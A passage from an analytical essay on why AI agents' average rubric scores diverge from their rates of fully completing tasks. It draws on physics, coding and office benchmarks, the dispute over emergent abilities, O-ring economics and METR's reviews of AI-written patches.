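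They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. To measure execution separately from planning, they gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and had them look up words and keep a running total. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

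If one mistake makes the next more likely, mistakes cluster in the same attempts. For a given average score, more attempts will then have no mistakes at all than if mistakes were independent.

### A physics benchmark that measures both

The best recent data on how partial scores relate to completion in research comes from physics. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai et al., 2026) introduces PhysClosureBench, a benchmark built from 50 published studies, most of them about how matter responds to intense or extremely short laser pulses. Each task gives the agent a question and the physical conditions. The agent has to choose a method, write and run the simulations, decide which checks are necessary and write a report, with no internet access and a time limit between 30 minutes and 12 hours. The team first reproduced every source result by hand to make sure the tasks were feasible.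 Seven models attempted each task three times, for a total of 1,050 attempts.

Every attempt gets two marks. The first is a partial score out of 10, with half a point for each of 20 criteria. The second is a closure level from 0 to 4, which measures how fully the investigation answers the question. Level 4, complete closure, requires all the essential evidence and a justified account of where the conclusion applies. At level 3, the main conclusion has support but important checks are missing. At level 2, something central, such as the physical mechanism, is unresolved.

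The grader judges complete closure separately from the points an attempt earned. Each task's rubric links certain of the 20 criteria to closure, so an attempt that misses a minor criterion can still achieve it. One unmet closure requirement, however, can block closure at almost any score. Some criteria apply only if the agent chose a certain method, and an agent that chose another method keeps the half point automatically.

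One task, for example, concerns the attoclock, an experiment that uses a rotating laser field to study how electrons escape from atoms. The agent had to find out whether the atom's pull on the departing electron could explain a shift in the electron's direction, and whether the explanation still held when that pull had a shorter range.

- Kimi K3 noticed that two of its calculations disagreed about the sign of the angle, fixed the error, explained the shift and stated the limits of its explanation. It scored 10 and reached complete closure.
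- GPT-5.6 Sol also explained the shift correctly, but one of its own checks had flagged that the strongest fields might be outside the range of its approximation, and its report did not deal with this. It scored 9.5 and reached level 3.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro produced usable curves and then described them wrongly, reporting a steady decrease where its own data rose. It scored 4.5 and reached level 2.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 6.29 out of 10, and reached complete closure in 32.7% of attempts. The last column of the table gives the number of independent parts, n, for which pⁿ equals each model's closure rate, where p is the model's average score divided by 10.

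| Model | Average score out of 10 | Complete closure | Equivalent number of independent parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.29 | 32.7% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83 | 22.7% | 2.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.17 | 19.3% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.50 | 10.7% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.46 | 7.3% | 2.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.28 | 5.3% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.85 | 0.7% | 4.0 |

If finishing a task required meeting 20 independent criteria, Claude Opus 5 would have finished about once in 10,000 attempts. With ten criteria, the rate would have been 1%. Instead, the models finish tasks about as often as they would if each task had two or three independent parts, so failures must cluster heavily. The pattern is surprisingly consistent for six of the seven models, and the estimate for the exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rests on a single success in 150 attempts.

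The clustering has at least two causes. Later criteria depend on earlier ones, so an agent that never gets a valid simulation has no results to interpret and no mechanism to defend. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance, made no progress in half of its attempts, yet it reached complete closure more often than three other models. Tasks also differ in difficulty, as METR's do. If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5, it would have succeeded at least once in three attempts on about 70% of them, and all three times on 3 or 4%. The actual figures were 50% and 18%.

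These results show no sign of a sudden jump in completion. Completion rises faster than the average score, but it was already rising among models that averaged less than half marks. However, the results come from seven models tested at about the same time, on physics rather than AI research. None averaged more than 6.3, so how completion changes at higher scores is unknown.

The scores of individual attempts are more informative than the averages. Of the 148 attempts that reached complete closure, 146 scored at least 8, so a lower score almost ruled out closure. But 83 of the 229 attempts that scored at least 8 (36%) did not reach complete closure, so a grader with a pass mark of 8 would also pass many incomplete attempts.

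Fifty-five of those 83 were at level 2, with something central unresolved, not just a final check missing. These 55 met nearly all the criteria for setting up the problem and producing the required results, but failed 16% of those for identifying the important features of the results and 21% of those for explaining the mechanism. The attempts that reached closure failed 2% and 3% of these criteria, respectively. The two groups differed mostly in how well the agents interpreted results they already had.

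The grading is the weakest part of the study. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the seven models tested, did all of it. Five people with physics training checked a selection of its decisions and agreed with 81.8% overall, but with only 75.9% (60 out of 79) on criteria linked to closure. Grading errors can compound, as agents' errors do. If closure on a task depended on five such decisions, and the grader had an independent 76% chance of getting each one right, it would get all five right only about a quarter of the time. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the team chose consequential decisions for checking, and a second round of grading reviewed whatever affected closure. Still, the true share of high-scoring attempts that fell short could differ noticeably from 36%.

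### Coding, phone and office tasks

Other benchmarks that report both measures show the same clustering. The most relevant to AI research is *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 61 programming tasks whose requirements grow, as they do when a user tries out a program and asks for more. In the main version, an automated user also reports faults, and the agent gets up to two chances to fix them before the next request. To finish a task, the agent must meet every requirement from every stage without breaking anything that worked at the start.

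The models finished 64.1% of their attempts and met 76.1% of the requirements on average. Even with only 3.4 groups of requirements per task on average, the completion rate would have been about 39% if failures were independent. The unfinished attempts had met only about a third of their requirements, so most were not near misses.

Much of the clustering comes from broken programs. Of the 263 failures, 69 happened mainly because the agent's changes stopped the program from compiling, starting or running properly, and 65 of those 69 met no requirements. When the program ran but behaved wrongly, the agent usually earned partial credit. Difficulty also varied a lot, with 14 tasks that every model finished and nine that none did.

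Feng and colleagues also measured how well agents recover from mistakes, which Ord could only infer. When an agent's first response at a stage failed the checks and it received a fault report, it got everything working within two more tries only 15.4% of the time. This supports Ord's suggestion that agents recover poorly, at least from mistakes they didn't catch themselves. Of the requirements that an agent had met and that later checks covered, 11.4% failed at some later stage.

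*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because passing a task there is almost the same as meeting all its criteria. In its 133 tasks, agents use apps on a simulated iPhone that holds one fictional person's messages, payments and travel plans. Given an image and a text description of each screen, Claude Opus 4.6 met 81% of the criteria on average and passed 52% of the tasks. If its success on each criterion were independent of its success on the others, it would have passed about 17%, since tasks have an average of 8.4 criteria.

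In *Bank-World*, a benchmark of simulated banking work, the two overall measures are close together because failing any mandatory requirement sets the score to zero. Only 130 of its 1,600 attempts earned a score between zero and full marks. For 800 attempts, the benchmark also records separately whether the agent made the right main decision and whether it completed the required actions. Agents made the right decision in 72% of these attempts and completed the actions in 52%. If the two were independent, agents would have managed both in 37% of attempts, but they did so in 50%, close to the maximum possible of 52%. This is to be expected, because an agent that decides on the wrong payment will rarely make the right one. Even so, 173 attempts had the right decision but incomplete actions.

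| Benchmark | Parts per task | Average partial score | Completion if parts were independent | Actual completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bank-World* (decision and actions only) | 2 | 62% | 37% | 50% |
| Feng and colleagues, 12 models | 3.4 | 76% | 39% | 64% |
| Jang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.4 | 81% | 17% | 52% |
| Mao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 63% | 0.01% | 33% |

The assumption that parts succeed or fail independently becomes less accurate as the number of parts grows, because a rubric with 20 items rarely describes 20 separate ways to fail. Applying p²⁰ to any of these benchmarks would predict almost no finished work until scores were very high, but finished work would appear earlier than that.

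*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates the slope. It tested three models, all now well behind the best, on 322 real freelance jobs from Upwork. An agent completes a job only if it meets every criterion an expert labelled critical or important. On the first try, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. Agents then revised some of the failed jobs using an expert's comments. This raised the average rubric score by 6 to 9 points and the completion rate by 11 to 14, so each extra point of score came with somewhat less than two points of completion. On a task with 20 independent parts, the slope would be almost 14 at a score of 98%.

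Clustering makes a hidden threshold less likely on these benchmarks, but it doesn't make average scores a reliable guide to completion. *ClawForge*, which tests agents on office work at a command line, has a group of tasks where something in the workspace is out of date and the agent must correct it without disturbing the rest. On these tasks, o3 and GPT-5.3-Codex had the same average score, 0.68 out of 1, but o3 completed 34% and GPT-5.3-Codex only 13%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.50 and completed 29%. Ranking the models by average score would therefore put Claude Opus 4.6 behind GPT-5.3-Codex, even though Claude Opus 4.6 completed more than twice as many tasks.

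The difference comes from how the models fail. Assuming a completed task earns full marks, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 0.63 on the tasks it failed, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 0.29. In many failures, the agent found the outdated item but made only part of the fix, for example by adding the corrected version without removing the old one.

Clustering can also weaken as models improve, which is the main reason not to extend today's gentle curves to higher scores. Models may first stop making mistakes that ruin a whole attempt, such as writing a program that won't start, and still make smaller, scattered ones. Feng and colleagues' results give this some support. Hy3, the weakest model they tested, broke the program in 17 of its 39 failures, and its failed attempts met about a fifth of their requirements. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no failures of that kind, and its failed attempts met more than half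 of their requirements. It had the highest partial score of the 12 models, 86.5%, yet finished one task fewer than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 82.2%. But GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts met only about a third of their requirements, so stronger models don't always fail by smaller margins. If failures do become more scattered, completion rates will move closer to pⁿ just as scores reach the range where pⁿ rises most steeply.

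## The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden rises in language models' scores on short questions well before anyone gave AI agents research tasks. The argument began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As long as the small models do no better than guessing, their results form a flat line, and extending that line does not predict a later rise.

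"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collects examples from families of models that differ mainly in their number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the compute used to train them. On simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size up to about 7 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA showed the same jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters scored no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Most of the examples came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tasks. Two of the researchers reviewed 210 of its tasks by hand and labelled 67 as emergent.

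Flat scores across model sizes can be misleading. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with 540 billion parameters, without the redesign they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection, that a test which accepts only an exact answer could make gradual gains look like a jump. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks using cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss improved even among small models whose test scores were flat. They still thought the objection was incomplete, because many of their cases were multiple-choice questions with no chain of steps to get wrong, and because scores on three text-writing tasks jumped even under measures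 that give partial credit.

### The case that the jumps are artefacts

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a theory. Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly as a model family grows, which is what researchers usually observe. With N parameters, the chance of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

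where c is positive and α is negative, so p climbs smoothly towards 1. An exact-match test on an answer of L tokens gives a score of about p^L, the formula from the previous section, which bends sharply upwards when L is large. Token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, comes to about L(1 − p) and has no such bend.

Small test sets make the upward bend in accuracy look like a sudden jump. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time will get a five-digit answer entirely right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions it will probably score zero, and a reader will conclude that it can't add at all. Testing only a few large models adds to the effect because it leaves out the sizes in between.

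Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models. They asked four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily. They then generated more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance on exact match, with accuracy falling by a roughly constant factor for each extra digit.

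Schaeffer and colleagues found jumps under at most five of 39 BIG-Bench measures, using a formula that compares the whole rise in a score with the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92% of the cases that Wei had labelled by hand. Multiple-choice grade awards the mark if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

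The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two measures, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The theory also fits multiple choice less well than arithmetic. A single question can flip from wrong to right after a tiny change in probabilities, but the average over hundreds of questions jumps only if many flip at about the same model size, and the choice of measure doesn't explain why they would.

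The image experiments show most clearly that a measure can create a jump. Nobody had claimed that image models gain abilities suddenly, so Schaeffer and colleagues set out to produce the effect. In one family of networks, which compressed and rebuilt small photographs, the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the photographs rebuilt to within a fixed error, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. Another family read handwritten digits, and its accuracy rose gradually with size. That improvement also looked sudden when a network scored only if it read a whole set of digits correctly.

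Their conclusion is more careful than their title. They write that previously claimed emergent abilities "might likely be a mirage", and that nothing in the paper should be taken to mean that large language models can't have such abilities. Elsewhere they go further and call the choice of measure "likely wholly responsible". The evidence supports their more careful claim. The choice of measure explains the GPT-3 arithmetic results well, and the paper shows that a jump in an exact score, on its own, reveals little about what changed inside the model.

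### Wei's reply

Wei accepted in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that some jumps disappear under measures that give partial credit, but denied that this makes them unimportant. For many tasks, only the exact answer counts. For example, the answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and giving 37 more credit than −2.591 doesn't help test whether a model can add.

He agreed that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the exact score. But he had seen no substantial evidence that it could, and his own team could not tell from its loss curves when accuracy would rise sharply. The GPT-3 experiment provides part of that evidence, since accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the theory predicts. But it relates two measures of existing models, and a forecast also requires the per-token accuracy of a model nobody has trained yet.

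Wei also pointed to tasks where scores jump even under measures that give partial credit, but this evidence is mixed. Some of those measures came from the ROUGE family, which scores a text by its overlap with reference answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that one ROUGE measure is itself very steep, so giving partial credit doesn't guarantee that a score rises in proportion to accuracy. Wei's better example is a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss, which the artefact theory assumes to be smooth, has a large kink.

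Another complaint was that the jumps come from plotting too few models. PaLM had only three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Wei granted that the curve might well look smooth with enough sizes in between, but replied that it would still be flat before rising, and that the flat stretch could not be used to predict the rise.

### Sharp changes in continuous measures

If the choice of measure explained everything, sharp changes should never appear in continuous measures. Several later studies found some that do.

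For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. They tested each model about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as the training loss fell. On the other four, which covered exams and maths word problems, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

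Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exam sets with continuous measures. The average probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until about the same loss and then rose. This is strong evidence against a pure measurement effect, because that average does not depend on a pass mark or on multiplying probabilities across steps. But they describe scores as climbing gradually after the threshold, so the scores did not jump there. They did not run this check on the maths problems, so those results still depend on exact-answer scoring.

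They also dispute the Brier-score result. On a four-option question where each option is equally likely to be correct, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75 (lower is better). Neither model's answers depend on the question, yet a model family that moved from the first strategy to the second would seem to improve smoothly. In their reconstruction, only the largest LaMDA model beat uninformed guessing on the four tasks whose jumps had supposedly disappeared. This is plausible but not certain, because they had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

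Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared 56 models using a variant of the Brier score that depends only on the probability of the correct option. Scores on MMLU and on an arithmetic set still rose sharply past a certain amount of training compute, though scores on a set of questions in Persian rose smoothly. When they sorted the questions by difficulty, they found that as models got larger, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled until scores on the easy questions began their second rise, at which point the overall score rose sharply.

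One of the hard questions asks which way heat "doesn't flow", according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models gave a probability of 29% to an answer that would be right without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one. They had learned some of the physics but didn't handle the negation. A flat average can therefore hide a lot of change, possibly including the flat stretches that Du and colleagues found. The exact shapes of the curves are uncertain because Wu and Lo sorted the questions by how the smaller models had done on them, which probably exaggerates the dip on the hard ones.

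Other evidence comes from following a single model through training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of models, describes the best-known case, the formation of induction heads. These components let a model continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting C after the sequence A B C A B. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The researchers tracked this ability by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the model gains from having more earlier text. This continuous measure changed abruptly, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

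Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that such breakthroughs are common and that averaging the loss across examples conceals them. Their method estimates how much of each change in a training example's loss came from the model's parameters moving in a particular direction. This is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved. The method then groups examples whose losses change at the same time. They tested it on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves identified the digit positions, and grouping them by their loss changes along particular directions also identified the skill of carrying.

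This is good evidence that a model learns separate skills at separate times, but weaker evidence that it learns each one abruptly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has one.

The evidence supports Barez and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. They leave open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanism. Even a sharp change in a continuous measure doesn't prove that the mechanism changed, because in some controlled experiments many components developed gradually and their combined effect was still abrupt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that both explanations can apply to the same case. A model might slowly acquire several prerequisites and then combine them into a new mechanism, while a pass-or-fail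 test makes the final step look sharper than it was.

### The fact that both arguments share

The relation between a graded score and an exact one is nonlinear. Both the claim that jumps are artefacts and the worry about hidden thresholds rest on this fact, though they sound like opposites.

Schaeffer and colleagues find that a graded score rises smoothly where the exact score jumps, and conclude that the model did not change suddenly. Critics of partial credit warn that the smooth graded score hides a jump in finished work. These conclusions are compatible. The GPT-3 experiment is a small example of a hidden threshold, since edit distance improved steadily while the share of correct answers rose sharply.

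The dispute is over which measure matters, and that depends on what someone wants to know. Per-token probabilities are more useful for studying how training changes a model, because an exact-match score also depends on the length of the answer. But someone deciding whether to trust the model with a company's accounts needs to know the share of correct totals, and a total with four of its five digits right could be worse than none. AI research includes both kinds of work, so the choice of measure depends on how much an incomplete result is worth.

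If a jump comes entirely from a known nonlinear relationship between two measures, as the artefact argument holds, then anyone who has the graded scores and knows that relationship can predict the jump. A jump in the graded scores themselves cannot be predicted this way, so evaluators worried about surprises should hope that Schaeffer and colleagues are right about most cases.

### When a jump disappears under a graded measure

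When a jump in the exact score disappears under a graded measure, the exact score alone gives no reason to think that the model changed suddenly. Concluding that there was never a jump goes further than the evidence supports, for at least four reasons.

The most basic objection is that the jump in the exact score is still there. Rescoring GPT-3's answers by edit distance did not change the answers. Someone who wanted correct sums would still have found the small models useless and the largest one useful.

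The graded measure may also be improving for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. A model's Brier score can improve because the model has stopped being overconfident, as the comparison of the two uninformed models shows. Wei and colleagues found something similar on three multiple-choice tasks. As the models grew, the loss fell on both the wrong and right options. The two loss curves separated only at the size where accuracy began to rise, so the earlier improvement had little to do with telling right answers from wrong ones.

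Averaging can also hide sudden gains. Suppose a rubric has 100 items, each testing one skill, and a series of models acquires every skill suddenly but at a different point. The average score rises one point at a time and looks smooth, even if one of those points is for the skill that matters most. This is a serious problem for research benchmarks with hundreds of criteria per task, because their total scores can be expected to rise smoothly whether models acquire the separate skills gradually or suddenly.

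Finally, a smooth line through a few points doesn't show how scores changed between them. The two largest GPT-3 models in the experiment had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. A graded score could have jumped anywhere in that gap and still looked steady on the chart. Sparse data weakens claims of smoothness as much as it weakened the original claims of emergence.

A jump that remains under one graded measure doesn't prove emergence either, because the measure itself may produce the jump, as the ROUGE example shows. More convincing evidence would combine several measures, results reported separately for easy and hard questions, and experiments that disable the supposed new mechanism to see whether the ability disappears. Zhao recommends such checks before accepting a claim of emergence.

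### Jumps between sizes, checkpoints and releases

People on both sides often move between three kinds of jump without saying so.

| Where the jump appears | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between model sizes | Parameters and compute, with a similar training method | GPT-3's arithmetic between 7 and 13 billion parameters |
| During one training run | The amount of training that one model has had | Induction heads forming after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens |
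| Between released models | Size, data, training methods and software, often all at once | PaLM passing tests that larger models had failed |

A sudden change during training need not produce a jump between model sizes. GPT-3 models of every size trained on 300 billion tokens, so a transition within the first 5 billion would normally be over long before testing. But the results from Du and colleagues connect the two. Their three models followed almost the same curve when they plotted scores against training loss, so a small model late in training scored about as well as a larger one did earlier. A family of finished models would then show a threshold between two sizes if the smaller one finished training with a loss above 2.2 and the larger one with a loss below it.

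Companies and governments mostly have to react to jumps between released models, the kind with the least evidence. Released models can differ greatly in training compute. PaLM's largest version took almost nine times as much as the middle one, so an ability that grew gradually over that range would look sudden to anyone who saw only those two models. That isn't a jump by the definition used here, because the increase in compute was large, but it could be just as surprising.

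Abilities can also appear without an increase in compute. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and LaMDA (137 billion) scored close to chance. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on all 14, although it had used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons, but nobody had isolated the cause because retraining the models to test each difference would have cost too much.

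Those 14 tasks come closest in this literature to showing the gap that critics of partial credit worry about, but they are weak evidence, because scoring above chance is far from doing a task reliably and the tasks were short questions, not research projects. They do show that a threshold measured in parameters or compute can move. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions, for instance, at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar results with 11 billion. A developer that plots an ability against compute and concludes that it is safely out of reach could therefore still find it in its next model, if that model has better data or training methods.

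## What an almost-working solution is worth

The argument for hidden thresholds assumes that incomplete results are worth little. One way to test this is to plot a result's value against its quality and see which curve fits real cases.

If value is proportional to quality, a result that is 80% right is worth 80% as much as a perfect one, and steadily rising scores mean steadily rising usefulness. If value is a step function of quality, a result is worth nothing below the usefulness threshold and has its full value above it. Steep curves fall between these extremes. If value is proportional to the square of quality, the 80% result has 64% of the full value, but if value is proportional to the tenth power, it has only 11%.

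Some gaps in proofs can be repaired and others are fatal, and often nobody can tell at first which kind they have. This complicates all-or-nothing scoring, which seems to suit proofs because an argument either proves the theorem or doesn't. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a gap, and Wiles needed about another year, and help from Richard Taylor, to get around it. The theorem remained unproved during that year, but much of the argument was sound and survived into the final version.

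The value of the corrupted training program depends on whether the team using it spots the fault, not on the program's quality. It is worth almost its full value to a team that does, but it leaves a team that misses the fault and builds further work on the useless model worse off than having no program.

A training method that delivers a third of the hoped-for gain comes closer to being worth a third as much, because even a small improvement to a model is useful. But it is worth nothing to a team that already has a method with the full gain, unless combining the two methods gives a larger gain.

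For a patch (a proposed set of changes to a program) that needs half an hour's repair, the natural measure is time:

time saved = time to do the job from scratch − time to check the patch − time to repair it

On a two-hour job with ten minutes of checking, this patch saves 80 minutes, or two-thirds of the work. The saving shrinks by one minute for each extra minute of repair. If the repair would take longer than doing the job from scratch, the user can throw the patch away and lose only the time spent checking.

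### What makes a near miss worthless

By that formula, a near miss is worthless when checking and repairing it take as long as doing the job. This happens when the rest of the work depends on the faulty part. If an experiment measured the wrong quantity, for example, the code may be fine, but the results and conclusions have to be thrown out.

Faults that nobody notices are worse. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating such a small token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Raising the budget and rerunning the experiment would be easy, but someone would first have to notice the mistake.

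A small fault can also ruin everything around it. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic model on this idea and named it after the part that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because the temperature at launch made its O-rings malfunction. In the model, a product requires n tasks, and each worker preserves on average some share s of the product's full value. The shares multiply:

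expected value = full value × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

With ten tasks and a share of 95% for each, the product keeps 60% of its value on average. At 99%, it keeps 90%. If nine workers manage 99% and the tenth only 50%, the value drops to 46% despite the excellent work on the other nine tasks. Extra workers wouldn't help, since Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

The pⁿ formula applies to value as well as completion, and it also holds when failures are partial. As Kremer points out, a share of 95% could mean that a worker ruins one product in twenty, or that every product loses 5% of its value. If each product takes ten tasks, workers of the first kind produce about six perfect products and four worthless ones out of ten, while workers of the second kind produce ten that are each worth about 60% of full value. Both kinds of loss occur in real products. Kremer gives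 the example of slightly flawed clothes, which sell at half price.

The steepness of the curve also depends on when someone finds the fault. In one version of Kremer's model, production has stages, and workers can spot a defective item before wasting more work on it. Rembrandt, for example, had one assistant prepare the canvas and another paint most of a figure, and painted the face and hands himself only if their work was acceptable. Suppose a product has ten stages of one hour each, a mistake at any stage makes it worthless, and checks take no time and are always right. The table gives the average hours of work for each good product. In its last row, workers can also redo a single stage, which isn't part of Kremer's version.

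| When someone finds a mistake | 80% success per stage | 95% success per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 93 hours | 17 hours |
| At once, but the product is lost | 42 hours | 13 hours |
| At once, and only that stage needs redoing | 12.5 hours | 10.5 hours |

In the top row, better work at each stage cuts the time needed by more than four-fifths. In the bottom row it saves only two hours, because even the less reliable workers were already nearly as productive as perfect ones. So the O-ring effect is strong where mistakes stay hidden or can't be undone, and weak where people can catch each mistake and redo only that step. If a bug in a month-long training run comes to light only at the end, the month and the computing budget are lost, even if the bug takes only ten minutes to fix.

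*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the same multiplication to the decision to automate tasks. In its model, firms automate in discrete steps, sometimes several tasks at once, even when the quality of automation improves smoothly. Using a related model, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that the return on better AI can follow a J-shaped path rather than rise steadily. Both results describe when firms benefit from AI rather than what AI can do, but they show how smooth technical progress could produce an uneven rise in usefulness.

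Epoch has a small example of such a step. In its tests, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, and Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. They had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making. They think the other outputs can still be helpful, but a person has to find and fix each mistake.

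### Code that passes its tests

The best evidence on how much work repair takes comes from programming, where METR compared code that passes automatic tests with code that a project could use. In its 2025 study, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 requests from two open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each request, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points).

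METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. One also had a fault in its core functionality that the maintainers' tests had missed.

Zero out of four is weak evidence about the true rate. If half of all test-passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about one time in 16.

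METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, and 26 minutes if the patch had passed the tests. The 11 patches that failed must therefore have averaged about 48 minutes. Doing the job from scratch would take 78 minutes, so a patch that passed would save about two-thirds of that time and one that failed about two-fifths. The value of a patch therefore rises gradually, with no sign of a jump at the point where the tests pass.

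These estimates probably overstate the time saved. They leave out the time to check a patch, and METR estimated the repair time by comparing each patch with the maintainer's finished solution, which a real user wouldn't have. METR calls the estimates very rough. Its trial of experienced open-source developers, from which it took the 18 tasks, found that early-2025 AI tools slowed them down. Those developers weren't simply repairing finished patches, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent that does two-thirds of a job saves two-thirds of the time.

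In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Of these, 265 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming requests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

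They accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by that figure, which turns a rate of 34%, for instance, into 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

The 68% also shows that the usefulness threshold isn't fixed. If each maintainer applies a sharp cutoff but their cutoffs differ, the share of patches they accept will rise gradually with quality. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the human patches they rejected were near misses.

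Accepting AI patches that were 80% of the way to meeting the maintainers' standard narrowed the gap between the benchmark score and the maintainers' judgement only from 35 points to 24, before any adjustment for the human baseline. Many of the rejected patches therefore needed more than minor polish.

METR also found progress that a merge rate would hide. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of attempts that passed both the tests and the maintainers' review hardly rose. But many attempts that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. If those patches are quicker to repair, as METR's earlier estimates suggest, Opus 4 was more useful than its merge rate showed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

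METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. All five models are also more than a year old. The study is better evidence that code can pass tests without being usable than of how often this happens today.

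Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that this sometimes happens with tests taken from open-source projects, because the developers wrote them to confirm one specific change and not to recognise every valid solution. METR checked a small sample and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 requests.

### Is 15% of the gain 15% of a discovery?

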